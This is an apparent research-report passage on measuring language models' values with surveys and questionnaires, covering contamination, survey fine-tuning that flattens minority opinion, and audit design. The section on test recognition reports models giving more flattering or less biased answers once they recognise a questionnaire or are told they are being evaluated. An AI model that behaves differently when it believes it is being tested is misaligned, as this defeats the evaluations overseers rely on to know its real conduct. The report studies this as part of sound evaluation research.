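Contamination can also look like drift in a model's values. OpinionQA, a dataset by Santurkar and colleagues, put the questions and answer distributions of 15 Pew polls in one public place. If a developer's next training run includes that dataset and the previous run didn't, the new model's survey answers may move closer to those of the American public of those years without any change in how the model treats its users. Some researchers train models on Pew survey answers deliberately, as in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025).

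### What models remember of the questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires. They used two personality questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and achievement.

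In the first task, a model received the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and had to write out the item. Software scored how close its version was in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. In the second, the model had to fill in a missing keyword, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". The remaining tasks were to match each item to the trait or value it measures, to work out how many points each answer option earns, and to choose the option that would earn a given score.

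| Task | GPT-5 | Average of 21 models | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item (similarity) | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Fill in the keyword | 79% | 39% | unknown for a model that never saw the items |
| Match items to traits (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.1 to 0.33 for guessing |
| Work out the points (average error) | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1.6 to 1.9 for guessing |
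| Hit a target score (average error) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.7 to 2.2 for guessing |

GPT-5 clearly remembers much of this material, but the evidence is far weaker for the average model. The average similarity score of 0.31 is no better than the 0.32 that Han and colleagues got by comparing each item with a short definition of the trait it measures. A model could therefore reach the average without remembering an item, by writing any plausible sentence about the trait, such as fairness. Ten of the 21 models scored above 0.32, and only GPT-5 scored above 0.5.

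The keyword task is harder to interpret, because some keywords are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Even models near the bottom of the ranking recovered about 41% of the keywords in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Only four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, recovered more than half of the keywords across all the questionnaires.

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.17, below the 0.30 for generic descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, but it refused 97% of the requests, so that figure is based on about three answers. GPT-5 scored 0.31 but filled in 81% of the keywords. It may have learned the items without their numbers, in which case the first task underestimates how much it has learned.

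The other three tasks may need only comprehension. Someone who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that an item about cruelty belongs under "care" and could work out which answer would give the highest care score. Han and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, which doesn't separate memory from understanding. Repeating the tasks with newly written items would separate the two. If GPT-5 matched and scored the new items just as well, we could infer little about contamination from its near-perfect results on the original ones.

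Han and colleagues did not establish whether contamination changes test results. Their study shows that some models have learned enough to produce a chosen profile on request, but not that they do so when researchers simply ask for their views.

### Whether models know the published results

Models usually deny having learned survey results when asked directly, but their denials are weak evidence that they haven't. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models about questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, and all three consistently said they did not recall the published results. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, made 180 direct requests for results from American, British and European surveys, and the models declined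 every one. But when he pressed them to give figures from memory, their accuracy improved slightly.

A model may also fail to use a result it has learned. In Huang and Lee's data, 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. The models predicted each person's answer from characteristics such as age and party, and put only 5% to 28% of respondents in that group. Either the models didn't know the overall figure, or it had little influence on their predictions about individuals.

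A better approach is to compare a model's accuracy on old surveys with its accuracy on polls that took place after its training. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, did this with 16 models, which had to estimate the percentage choosing each option without searching the web. The team expressed accuracy as a number of people: a model is worth *r* respondents if its predictions are on average as accurate as a survey of *r* people chosen at random. The formula is

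*r* = *V* / *G*

where *G* is the model's mean squared error, added up over the answer options, and *V* is the variance of a single person's answer, added up in the same way. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, *V* is 0.5. A model that is typically five points off on each option has a *G* of 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, and is worth 100 respondents.

The table shows results for the two models that did best overall on the older surveys. The last column shows the score of a program that always gives every option the same share, which indicates how easy the questions are.

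| Questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (21) | 345 | 56 | 7.3 |
| Pew's American panel, from OpinionQA (160) | 79 | 38 | 3.0 |
| European Social Survey (160) | 45 | 36 | 7.3 |
| WVS and Pew's surveys abroad, from GlobalOpinionQA (140) | 13 | 12 | 3.5 |
| New American polls, October and November 2026 (149) | 54 | 44 | 4.6 |

Claude Fable 5.2's result on the General Social Survey stands out, and Bang and colleagues suspect memorisation. On an evenly split question, a random sample of 345 people is typically off by almost three points, and one of 54 people by about seven. The GSS questions are somewhat easier, since guessing an equal share for every answer is also more accurate on them than on the new polls, but this is far too small an effect to explain the difference. But there were only 21 GSS questions, so a few unusually good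 predictions could account for much of the difference.

The evidence on whether models have already learned Pew's American surveys is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 did better on the old Pew questions than on the new polls, while GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse. Unlike the old questions, the new polls mostly cover politics around an election, and the models had no access to the latest news, so lower scores on them could reflect ignorance of recent events.

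Large-scale memorisation of the international questions seems unlikely. A sample of 13 people is typically off by about 14 points on an evenly split question, and a model that had learned the tables should be much more accurate than that. Durmus and colleagues published these tables in 2023, so a file can be public for years without models learning its contents in a usable form.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, similarly argues that memorisation is unlikely because models' predictions are far from perfect. This argument is good against complete recall but weaker against partial recall. A model that had memorised the answers to one question in ten would still look mediocre overall, and its results on those questions would be misleading.

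Models' estimates of how people in different countries answer surveys also suggest general knowledge more than memorised tables. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) had four models estimate the answers of people in 40 countries to WVS questions. When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it fairly close to its latest position on the WVS cultural map. But for individual countries, the survey wave that best matched a model's estimate was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference, although a model that had learned the tables could have used the year to find the right figures.

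Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tried to separate recall from inference by giving models contradictory clues. Four models estimated what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots' willingness to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The prompts included facts about each country, such as how many people were actually willing. Swapping the countries' names but not the facts changed the average error by less than a point. If the models had been recalling stored figures by country, the swap should have raised the error much more.

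But this shows only that models use relevant facts when given them. In most comparisons with human surveys, the prompt contains at most the name of a country. With only the name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was still within 7.6 points on average. Swapping names in the longer prompts can't show whether that accuracy came from memory of the survey or from general knowledge.

Unpublished results would be a cleaner test. Doudkin came close to this by using raw answers from a 2024 American survey to calculate results that no published table contained, for three narrow demographic groups. Neither simulating respondents nor asking the model directly was more accurate than repeating the national figures, which were off by seven points on average. For published national results, asking models directly gave an average error of about six points, half that of simulated respondents. This is consistent with models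 relying on what they have learned about national results, but small groups are harder to predict anyway, and three groups are too few to settle the question.

There is even less evidence for the moral judgment datasets. The stories in *Scruples* come from public Reddit posts, so models have plausibly been trained on at least some of them. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the labels. Farid and colleagues found that the same models scored much higher in English on the commonsense part of ETHICS than on a newer dataset. This could be because the models saw ETHICS in training, but it could equally be because ETHICS is easier. *SimBench* found that models predict Moral Machine choices less accurately than answers to opinion surveys, though both are public.

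### How models answer when they recognise a test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that models can show the same social desirability bias as people who face an interviewer. They gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, with a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 answered 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers suggested a more outgoing, conscientious and agreeable character with fewer worries. The average shift was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large.

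Recognizing the survey seems the most likely cause of the change in models' answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey and then asked a single question, this had roughly the same effect as asking five questions at once. Other effects of answering many questions in one conversation, such as a tendency to stay consistent, would not explain this result.

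The shift was just as large when the team paraphrased the questions. A model can recognise the kind of test an item belongs to without having memorised the item, so keeping the exact wording out of the training data would not solve the problem. Reversing the items, so that agreement indicated the less attractive trait, cut the shift by about half.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and questions about values differ from questions about personality. Almost everyone would rather seem conscientious than careless, but no answer about obedience or homosexuality is desirable everywhere. If a model does shift its answers to questions about values, the direction probably depends on whose approval its training rewarded. The high scores for care and fairness on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire could reflect such a shift. Or developers may have trained models to care about harm and fairness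 in every setting, in which case the questionnaire measures the models' values correctly.

Some evidence is more directly about values. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites work by Ye and colleagues in which models avoided less admirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealed them when prompted indirectly. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a task in which a model's own values can bias its answers. Almost all models showed much less bias when told that the prompt was part of an evaluation. When they weren't told, most showed little sign of suspecting a test.

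That last result could be reassuring for tests that resemble ordinary requests, but a questionnaire with numbered statements and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" is very easy to recognise as a test.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to paraphrase the questions, but this doesn't stop the shift towards desirable answers. It also means the model's answers are no longer directly comparable with the old human data, because the people of 2017 answered the original wording. Rewording can matter a great deal, as it did in Slovakia's census. If a model's answers to a reworded question differ from the old answers by 12 points, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the new wording.

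Researchers could estimate the effect of the wording by giving both versions to a new sample of people. But those people would be answering after chatbots arrived, and using the estimate as a correction assumes that the wording would have had the same effect in 2017.

Writing new items that measure the same value has the same drawback and takes more work, because psychologists have to check that the new items work. The items also stop being new once someone publishes them.

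Keeping items private keeps them out of training data for longer, but then outsiders can't check the test. Testing a commercial model on the items also sends them to its developer. And a private item can be used to compare a model with the public of the past only if someone asked people the question before 2022 and kept both the question and the results private.

Changing the question format can make it harder for models to choose answers just because they look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, paired personality statements that were almost equally desirable and asked which was more accurate. Nine models played 50 invented characters, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. The second instruction caused large shifts in ordinary ratings but much smaller ones when models chose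 between paired statements. Those choices still largely reflected the characters' assigned personalities, though results varied between models.

This measures how far models can fake when told to, which may be more than they do unprompted. The matched-pair format also fits old survey data poorly, because most WVS questions and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had people rate one thing at a time. Those ratings can't show which option people would have chosen from a carefully matched pair.

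Researchers can keep the original questions by using results published after a model's training. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) did this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that follows the same families over time. The survey's 2021 wave came out in October 2024, and the version of GPT-4 tested had a training cutoff of April 2023. The answers therefore predated ChatGPT but were not in the model's training data. This method works only for models trained before the results are released. Claude Fable 5.2 has a reported training cutoff of June 2026, and few surveys from before 2022 remain unpublished.

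New waves of a survey avoid that shortage but bring back the problem of respondents who have used AI. They also aren't entirely new to a model that has learned earlier waves, because most answers change slowly. In Bang and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to 75 respondents on weekly poll questions that pollsters asked repeatedly and to 28 on questions they asked only once.

Doudkin's approach of calculating unpublished results from old raw data may be the best compromise for a fixed reference point. It keeps the original wording and date, and it works for any survey whose individual answers are available. However, it is less precise, because the results most likely to be unpublished are those for small groups. With 100 people in a group, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, as large as the change that might trigger a review of a model. The approach also doesn't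 stop a model from recognising the questions.

For routine monitoring, it makes sense to keep the original questions and use paraphrases only as a check. If a model estimates that 60% of people can be trusted on the original question and 58% on a faithful rewording, the exact wording probably isn't triggering a memorised answer. If it estimates 37%, the published American figure, on the original but 60% on five rewordings, the match with the public is probably worthless.

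## What happens when models are tuned to match survey answers

A model can pick up survey results by accident, but a developer can also train it on them deliberately to make it answer more like the public. This usually moves the model's survey answers closer to people's. But the model may give the majority's answer every time, which loses the disagreement among people. Its questionnaire answers may also change while its advice to users stays the same. And once a survey has been used for training, it can no longer serve as an independent check on the model.

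### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the general version, now known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to teaching to the test, which can raise pupils' marks without teaching them much of the subject.

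The damage depends on the circumstances. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. To represent optimisation, they consider only cases in which *M* is above some threshold, and then keep raising the threshold. They distinguish four outcomes:

- The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, so there is no Goodhart effect.
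- The correlation between measure and goal fades among the highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. This benign case occurs when both *G* and *ξ* follow a normal distribution and *G* varies more. If they are independent and *G* has three times the variance, each extra point on the measure still brings about three quarters of a point of the goal.
- The goal stalls below its maximum. This can happen when the discrepancy takes extreme values much more often than the goal does, because the highest scores then mostly reflect the discrepancy.
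- The goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large discrepancies mostly occur where the goal is low, so selecting the highest scores selects the worst cases.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which optimising the measure is at first useful, then useless and finally harmful.

A score for matching a survey has a maximum, so these results about extreme values don't carry over exactly. But it may still be easier for a model to raise its score in some way other than representing people better, and with one common scoring method it is very easy.

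### Why exact matching erases the minority

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, and a model scores a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. If it always answers yes, it scores 60%. If it answers yes 60% of the time, as people do, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, so it loses eight points by representing the minority.

When a question has two answers and the majority's share is *p*, a model that gives each answer as often as people do has an expected accuracy (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) lower than one that always gives the majority answer. The gap is largest when people split 75 to 25, at 12.5 percentage points. Partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale can still reward giving the same answer every time. If a model loses credit in proportion to how many options it is off by, it scores best by always giving the median answer.

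The logarithmic score rewards a model for matching the full distribution of answers. The model gives a probability for each option, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option a person chose. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the share of the population that chose each option. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Squared error in the probabilities also works, as does comparing the two answer distributions directly, for instance with the Wasserstein distance.

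The table applies several measures to the same question. Spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, so 1 is ideal.

| Model's answers | Exact match | Distance from the public | Spread | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 60% | 40 points | 0 | infinite |
| Yes 60% of the time | 52% | 0 points | 1 | 0.67 |
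| Yes 40% of the time | 48% | 20 points | 1 | 0.75 |

The last row shows the risk of relying on spread alone, because a model's answers can vary exactly as much as people's do even when its majority answer is the opposite of theirs.

Exact matching can mislead in practice too. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested an existing method that combines several models trained on material from different communities. The method identified American groups' most common answer about 44% of the time, compared with 27% for ordinary prompting. But its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 from giving every option an equal share.

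Some training sets contain no minority answers. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) reduced all the answers to each World Values Survey question to a single label, which was the median in their basic version. These labels don't show whether 51% or 99% of people were on that side, so a model can't learn it from them.

### How much disagreement is left after tuning

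*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others, using 10,000 answers from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and how traditional the person's outlook was. The model had to give that person's answer.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the other less so. For DPO, Ziaei used each respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different answer given by someone else as the rejected one.

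The table shows results for Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen 3.5. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, measured in steps of the answer scale. Tulu 3 was developed from Llama 3.1, a pretrained model.

| Model | Exact match | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3, before survey tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
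| Tulu 3, after DPO on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5, before survey tuning | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5, after supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5, after DPO | 53.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The tuned Tulu 3 had the highest accuracy of all the models, 57.9%, but only half the human spread. Always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, only 5.3 points lower. Always giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, with no spread.

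The tuned Tulu 3 kept 70% to 87% of the spread in people's answers in Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Yet its accuracy was 61% for Nigerians and 53% for Americans, so anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that it represents Nigerians better.

Disagreement disappeared most clearly on the question of whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The tuned Tulu 3 answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.4 on the ten-point scale. Most developers would want an assistant to give that answer when asked for its own view, but it misdescribes opinion in Kenya. GPT-4o, which had no survey tuning, also answered "never" every time, so the tuning is not the only possible cause.

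Most of the loss of spread happened before the survey tuning. The first stage of general training to follow instructions cut the spread from 1.22 to 0.59, and the survey tuning later reduced it from 0.64 to 0.50. Some loss was unavoidable because Ziaei took each model's most probable answer, so people with identical descriptions got identical answers. Ziaei calculates that even an ideal predictor of the average answer for each description would keep only about 31% of the spread. The spread for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya was below that level.

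Sampling the tuned Tulu 3's answers at random hardly helped. It changed 3.7% of the answers and raised their spread from 0.50 to 0.51, so after tuning the model put almost all its probability on one answer per person.

### Why the training method matters

Ziaei is probably right to blame the training objective, but wrong that ordinary training on individual answers pushes a model towards the average answer for each description. Minimising squared error between answers would do that, but supervised fine-tuning uses the logarithmic score, which rewards matching the full distribution, and it reduced Qwen's spread only slightly.

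DPO is different. A setting called *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. On a yes-or-no question where a share *p* of similar people say yes, the method's theoretical end point multiplies the model's initial odds of answering yes by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

Ziaei set *β* to 0.05. With *p* at 60%, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000. Training normally stops well before that point, but it still pushes a 60-40 split towards near-unanimity.

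Even a reward based on the human distribution can make a model's answers less varied. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer according to how common that answer was among people in the same country. In the 60-40 example, yes would earn 1 point and no would earn 0.67, so the model would still score highest by always saying yes. Accuracy rose to 47.5% and spread fell to 0.21.

Ziaei also tried two ways to restore the spread of answers. The first sent 5% of the questions to the untuned Qwen instead of the tuned Tulu 3, which raised the overall spread on held-out data from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. The second asked GPT-4o for a probability for each option and drew answers from those probabilities. This restored the spread on the question about wife-beating, but produced twice the human spread on the question of whether family is important, where almost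 everyone agrees. Accuracy fell by 12 points, though the Wasserstein distance improved.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a sharper loss of diversity even with supervised fine-tuning. They trained six small models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then had the models answer as other respondents from the same countries. Alignment, the average similarity between a model's answers and those of the people it imitated, rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity, the average difference between a model's answers when it imitated people from different countries, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 for every model. Among the real respondents, it was 37.9.

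The tuned models often used barely more than one option per question, while people used 3.6 on average. The models' preferred option wasn't always the most popular one among people. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a safe middle option close to most people's answers. But by their own similarity score, "trust somewhat" would have earned about 79 points and the models' choice only 74, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

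### Evidence that tuning can preserve disagreement

Suh and colleagues trained four pretrained models on the full distributions of answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners or Democrats, to 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each group and question, the training minimised the KL divergence of the group's answer distribution from the model's, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that a sizeable minority chose.

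They then tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table shows the Wasserstein distances for the smallest and largest Llama models. The last row shows the distance that results from randomly sampling human respondents, which no model can be expected to go below.

| | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
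| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompting only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompting only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human sampling error | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Across the four models, tuning reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompting method. Suh and colleagues report a reduction of up to 46% in their summary, but the distances they list don't support that. The improvement on the General Social Survey was just as large, even though another organisation runs it with different methods.

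Tuning also improved the match for groups missing from the training data. Suh and colleagues did not train Llama 2 7B on any age groups, but for each age group, tuning closed 38% to 55% of the gap between the model's original distance from the human answers and the sampling error. The tuned model also responded to the group named in the prompt. Its answers were closer to those of real college graduates when it was prompted to answer as a college graduate than when it was prompted to answer as someone who hadn't finished high school. The model did not show this pattern before tuning.

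*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using individual answers instead of complete distributions. It covers four small models and three surveys, including the WVS and the General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical diversity of answers was within 10% of the ideal value in all 12 combinations of model and survey. A small training set can make calibration worse, as happened at first with one model.

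It is unclear why Zhang and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning did so much worse. Their 280 training respondents each answered up to 31 questions, which could give more than 8,000 examples, so a lack of data is not an obvious explanation. Zhang and colleagues also measured differences between countries, and a model could reproduce the disagreement within each country fairly well while treating all countries alike.

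Tuning on survey answers doesn't have to erase minority views. Ziaei's tuned models moved closer to the human distributions in every run with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, though their answers became less varied. But the pretrained Llama 3.1, with no survey tuning, was slightly closer. A developer who needs an accurate picture of disagreement might do better to start from a pretrained model, as Suh and colleagues did.

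### Improvements that hide losses elsewhere

An average improvement can hide large losses for some groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared the Polish model Bielik's answers about the importance of God in people's lives with those of 63 groups in the United States, Slovakia and China. They then trained the model to match the five groups it represented worst, all American, using only questions unrelated to religion. Its distance from those groups fell by 17% on average.

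The model's distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50%. The training had pushed its answers up the scale for almost every group. This brought them closer to the answers of Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7, but further from those of Chinese respondents, who average 2.8. The five worst-represented groups were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards. Across the 58 groups that Czolgowski and Iyasele had not targeted, the average change was not statistically significant, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

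After a small Qwen model was trained on the five groups whose answers it had matched worst, all Chinese, its answers moved further from those of four of the groups. These results come from a single test question, and the training used only each group's most common answer. Even so, they are a good reason to report results by country and group.

Tuned models can also get the correlations between answers wrong. Suppose half of a population attends church weekly and half opposes abortion, and these are mostly the same people. A model that gets both percentages right but draws each answer independently will make a quarter of its simulated respondents churchgoers who accept abortion. Methods that train on one question at a time, like Suh and colleagues', don't penalise this error.

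In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in OpinionGPT, a set of versions of one small model, each trained on a different group's Reddit posts, such as those of Germans or conservatives. For ten groups and 175 WVS questions, they calculated which average answers rise and fall together from group to group, then correlated this pattern with the one in human answers.

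For all but two of the groups, OpinionGPT was closer to the human distributions on single questions than the same base model with persona prompting. But its pattern correlated with the human one at only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for persona prompting and 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample. When the questions were grouped into 12 topics, the correlation with the human pattern was −0.02 for OpinionGPT and 0.24 for persona prompting.

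This is only indirect evidence about survey tuning, because OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts rather than survey answers. Its versions were also trained separately, which may have weakened the relations between groups. The same test on a model like Suh and colleagues' would be more informative.

### Whether tuning reaches beyond the questionnaire

The studies by Ziaei, Suh and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested models only on multiple-choice questions, so they can't show whether a tuned model also gives different advice.

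*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) checks free-form answers after tuning and argues that they should not change drastically, because the training affects only which answer letter the model picks. This is reassuring for a developer who worries about breaking the model, but it also means that the tuning may have failed if the goal was to bring the model's conversations closer to the public's values.

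In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether WVS tuning helps a model identify offensive messages. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of ten cultures. They also gave each version MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the ten versions.

| | Offensive messages, before | After | Factual knowledge, before | After |
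|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 33.6 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 30.0 | 28.0 | 45.4 | 42.8 |

The instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as an assistant, lost two to three points on both tests. The pretrained model improved at identifying offensive messages, possibly because it had learned to follow the answer format better. Its share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15%.

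Scores for factual knowledge fall slightly on average, but this may not mean that the models forgot facts. After tuning, the pretrained model's score ranged from 20 for the Turkish version to 49 for the Bengali one. Because the versions were trained on the same questionnaire, differences that large look more like trouble answering the test properly than lost knowledge.

The training also did little to make each version specialize in its own culture. Ideally, the Korean version would be the best of the ten at judging Korean messages. Adilazuarda and colleagues measured this with a score that reaches 1 if every version is the best on its own culture, and the instruction-tuned model scored 0.76. Adding short scenarios about local etiquette to the training data raised the score to 0.89 and improved the results on both tests. The scenarios helped two other models less, and made one of them slightly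 worse on both tests.

There is little evidence that training on survey answers changes what a model does in other settings. Suh and colleagues caution that a model tuned on human opinions does not necessarily share human values or behaviour. They also warn that indiscriminately tuning models to match survey answers as closely as possible could cause severe harm.

### Separating training data from audit data

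To audit a tuned model, a developer needs data held back from training, and some kinds are much more useful than others.

Holding back respondents, as Zhang and colleagues did, is the weakest check. The model has already learned how other people from the same countries answered the same questions, and the held-back respondents will give similar percentages.

Holding back questions is better, as long as no trace of them remains in the training data. Qi and colleagues rewrote each of 94 WVS questions 20 times and kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. A random split of the 1,880 versions would have put rewordings of nearly every test question in the training data. Traces can also be harder to spot. Two of Ziaei's six test questions had helped determine how traditional or liberal each respondent's description was, so the prompts contained part of the answer. Leaving those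 two out did not change the main result.

Even questions that were never in the training data can lose their value as an independent check. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reports that tuning on any one topic improved the match to survey answers on virtually every other topic. Suppose tuning moves a model's answer to a held-back question from 75% approval to 61%, and the public is at 60%. The tuning may have changed how the model treats the subject in general, or it may have taught the model to fill in questionnaires like an American, and the held-back question can't show which.

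If a tuned model also does well on a completely different survey, such as the General Social Survey in Suh and colleagues' test, it hasn't merely learned one organisation's style. But it may still have learned errors that surveys share. If most surveys overrepresent people who help their neighbours, a model tuned on one of them will score well on the others too. An audit should therefore also test the model in another format, such as free-form advice on the same subjects, and compare its replies before and after tuning.

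Audit data can also become a target without direct training on them. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally close to the public, and measurement noise typically shifts a version's audit result by three points. If the developer releases the version with the best result, it will look almost six points closer to the public than it really is. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe this kind of selection mathematically. It can happen even if every engineer follows the rules about training data.

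A sensible developer would decide before any tuning which surveys are for training and which are for auditing, and have someone outside the tuning team run the audit. The auditor should report several measures for each country and group, including the distance between distributions and the spread. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several measures to reduce Goodhart effects, though a developer could eventually optimise for the combination too. If the audit results influence which version the developer releases, the next audit needs different data.

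For the same reason, a developer who wants to use pre-2022 answers as a fixed reference point should not train on all of them. Nobody can now ask the public of 2017 more questions.

Outsiders might be able to check whether a developer has kept to such a split. Qi and colleagues tuned a model on average WVS answers from different regions and showed that someone with access to its internal numbers could often tell which region a record came from. They consider this a privacy risk, but an auditor might use a similar method to detect undisclosed training on a survey. The method would not work on most commercial models, because their developers keep those numbers secret.

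## How quickly recorded values go out of date

A developer can keep answers collected in 2017 away from the training team, but the answers still go out of date as the public changes. People change their minds, and older people die while younger ones reach adulthood. Researchers can correct for both by putting the same questions to a new sample. The questions can also go out of date, when their wording takes on a new meaning or issues arise that they don't cover, and asking the same questions again won't fix that.

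Suppose newcomers have taken the place of a share *r* of the adult population since the last survey. The change in approval of some practice is then:

change = (1 − *r*) × (change among people present both times) + *r* × (newcomers' approval − earlier approval among those who have gone)

If newcomers replace 15% of a population, and 80% of the newcomers approve of a practice compared with 40% of the people they replaced, approval rises by six percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

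### Whether adults change their minds

Ordinary repeated surveys make it hard to tell which part of this sum matters more. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, lists three influences on people's answers: growing older, current events, and experiences that a generation shared when young. A person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth, so researchers must estimate three effects from only two independent facts.

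In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) used the General Social Survey to estimate how much of the change in Americans' answers was associated with survey year and how much with birth year. Their results suggested that most cultural change comes from one generation replacing another.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly is a more direct test. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed three groups of adults three times each, at two-year intervals. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to compare two accounts of how people answer. In one, adults have settled dispositions, and their answers wobble around a fixed personal baseline. In the other, they actively update their views, so each change of mind becomes the new baseline. The test was to predict a person's third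 answer from the first two:

expected third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

If *φ* is 0.5, an answer from two years ago predicts a person's current answer no better than one from four years ago, which suggests a settled disposition. If *φ* is close to 1, the more recent answer makes the older one redundant, which suggests that people update their views. The other number, *β*, measures how consistent people's answers are.

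In three separate interviews, 2,259 people answered whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 changed their answer. If all of these changes were temporary, about half of those people (129) should have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

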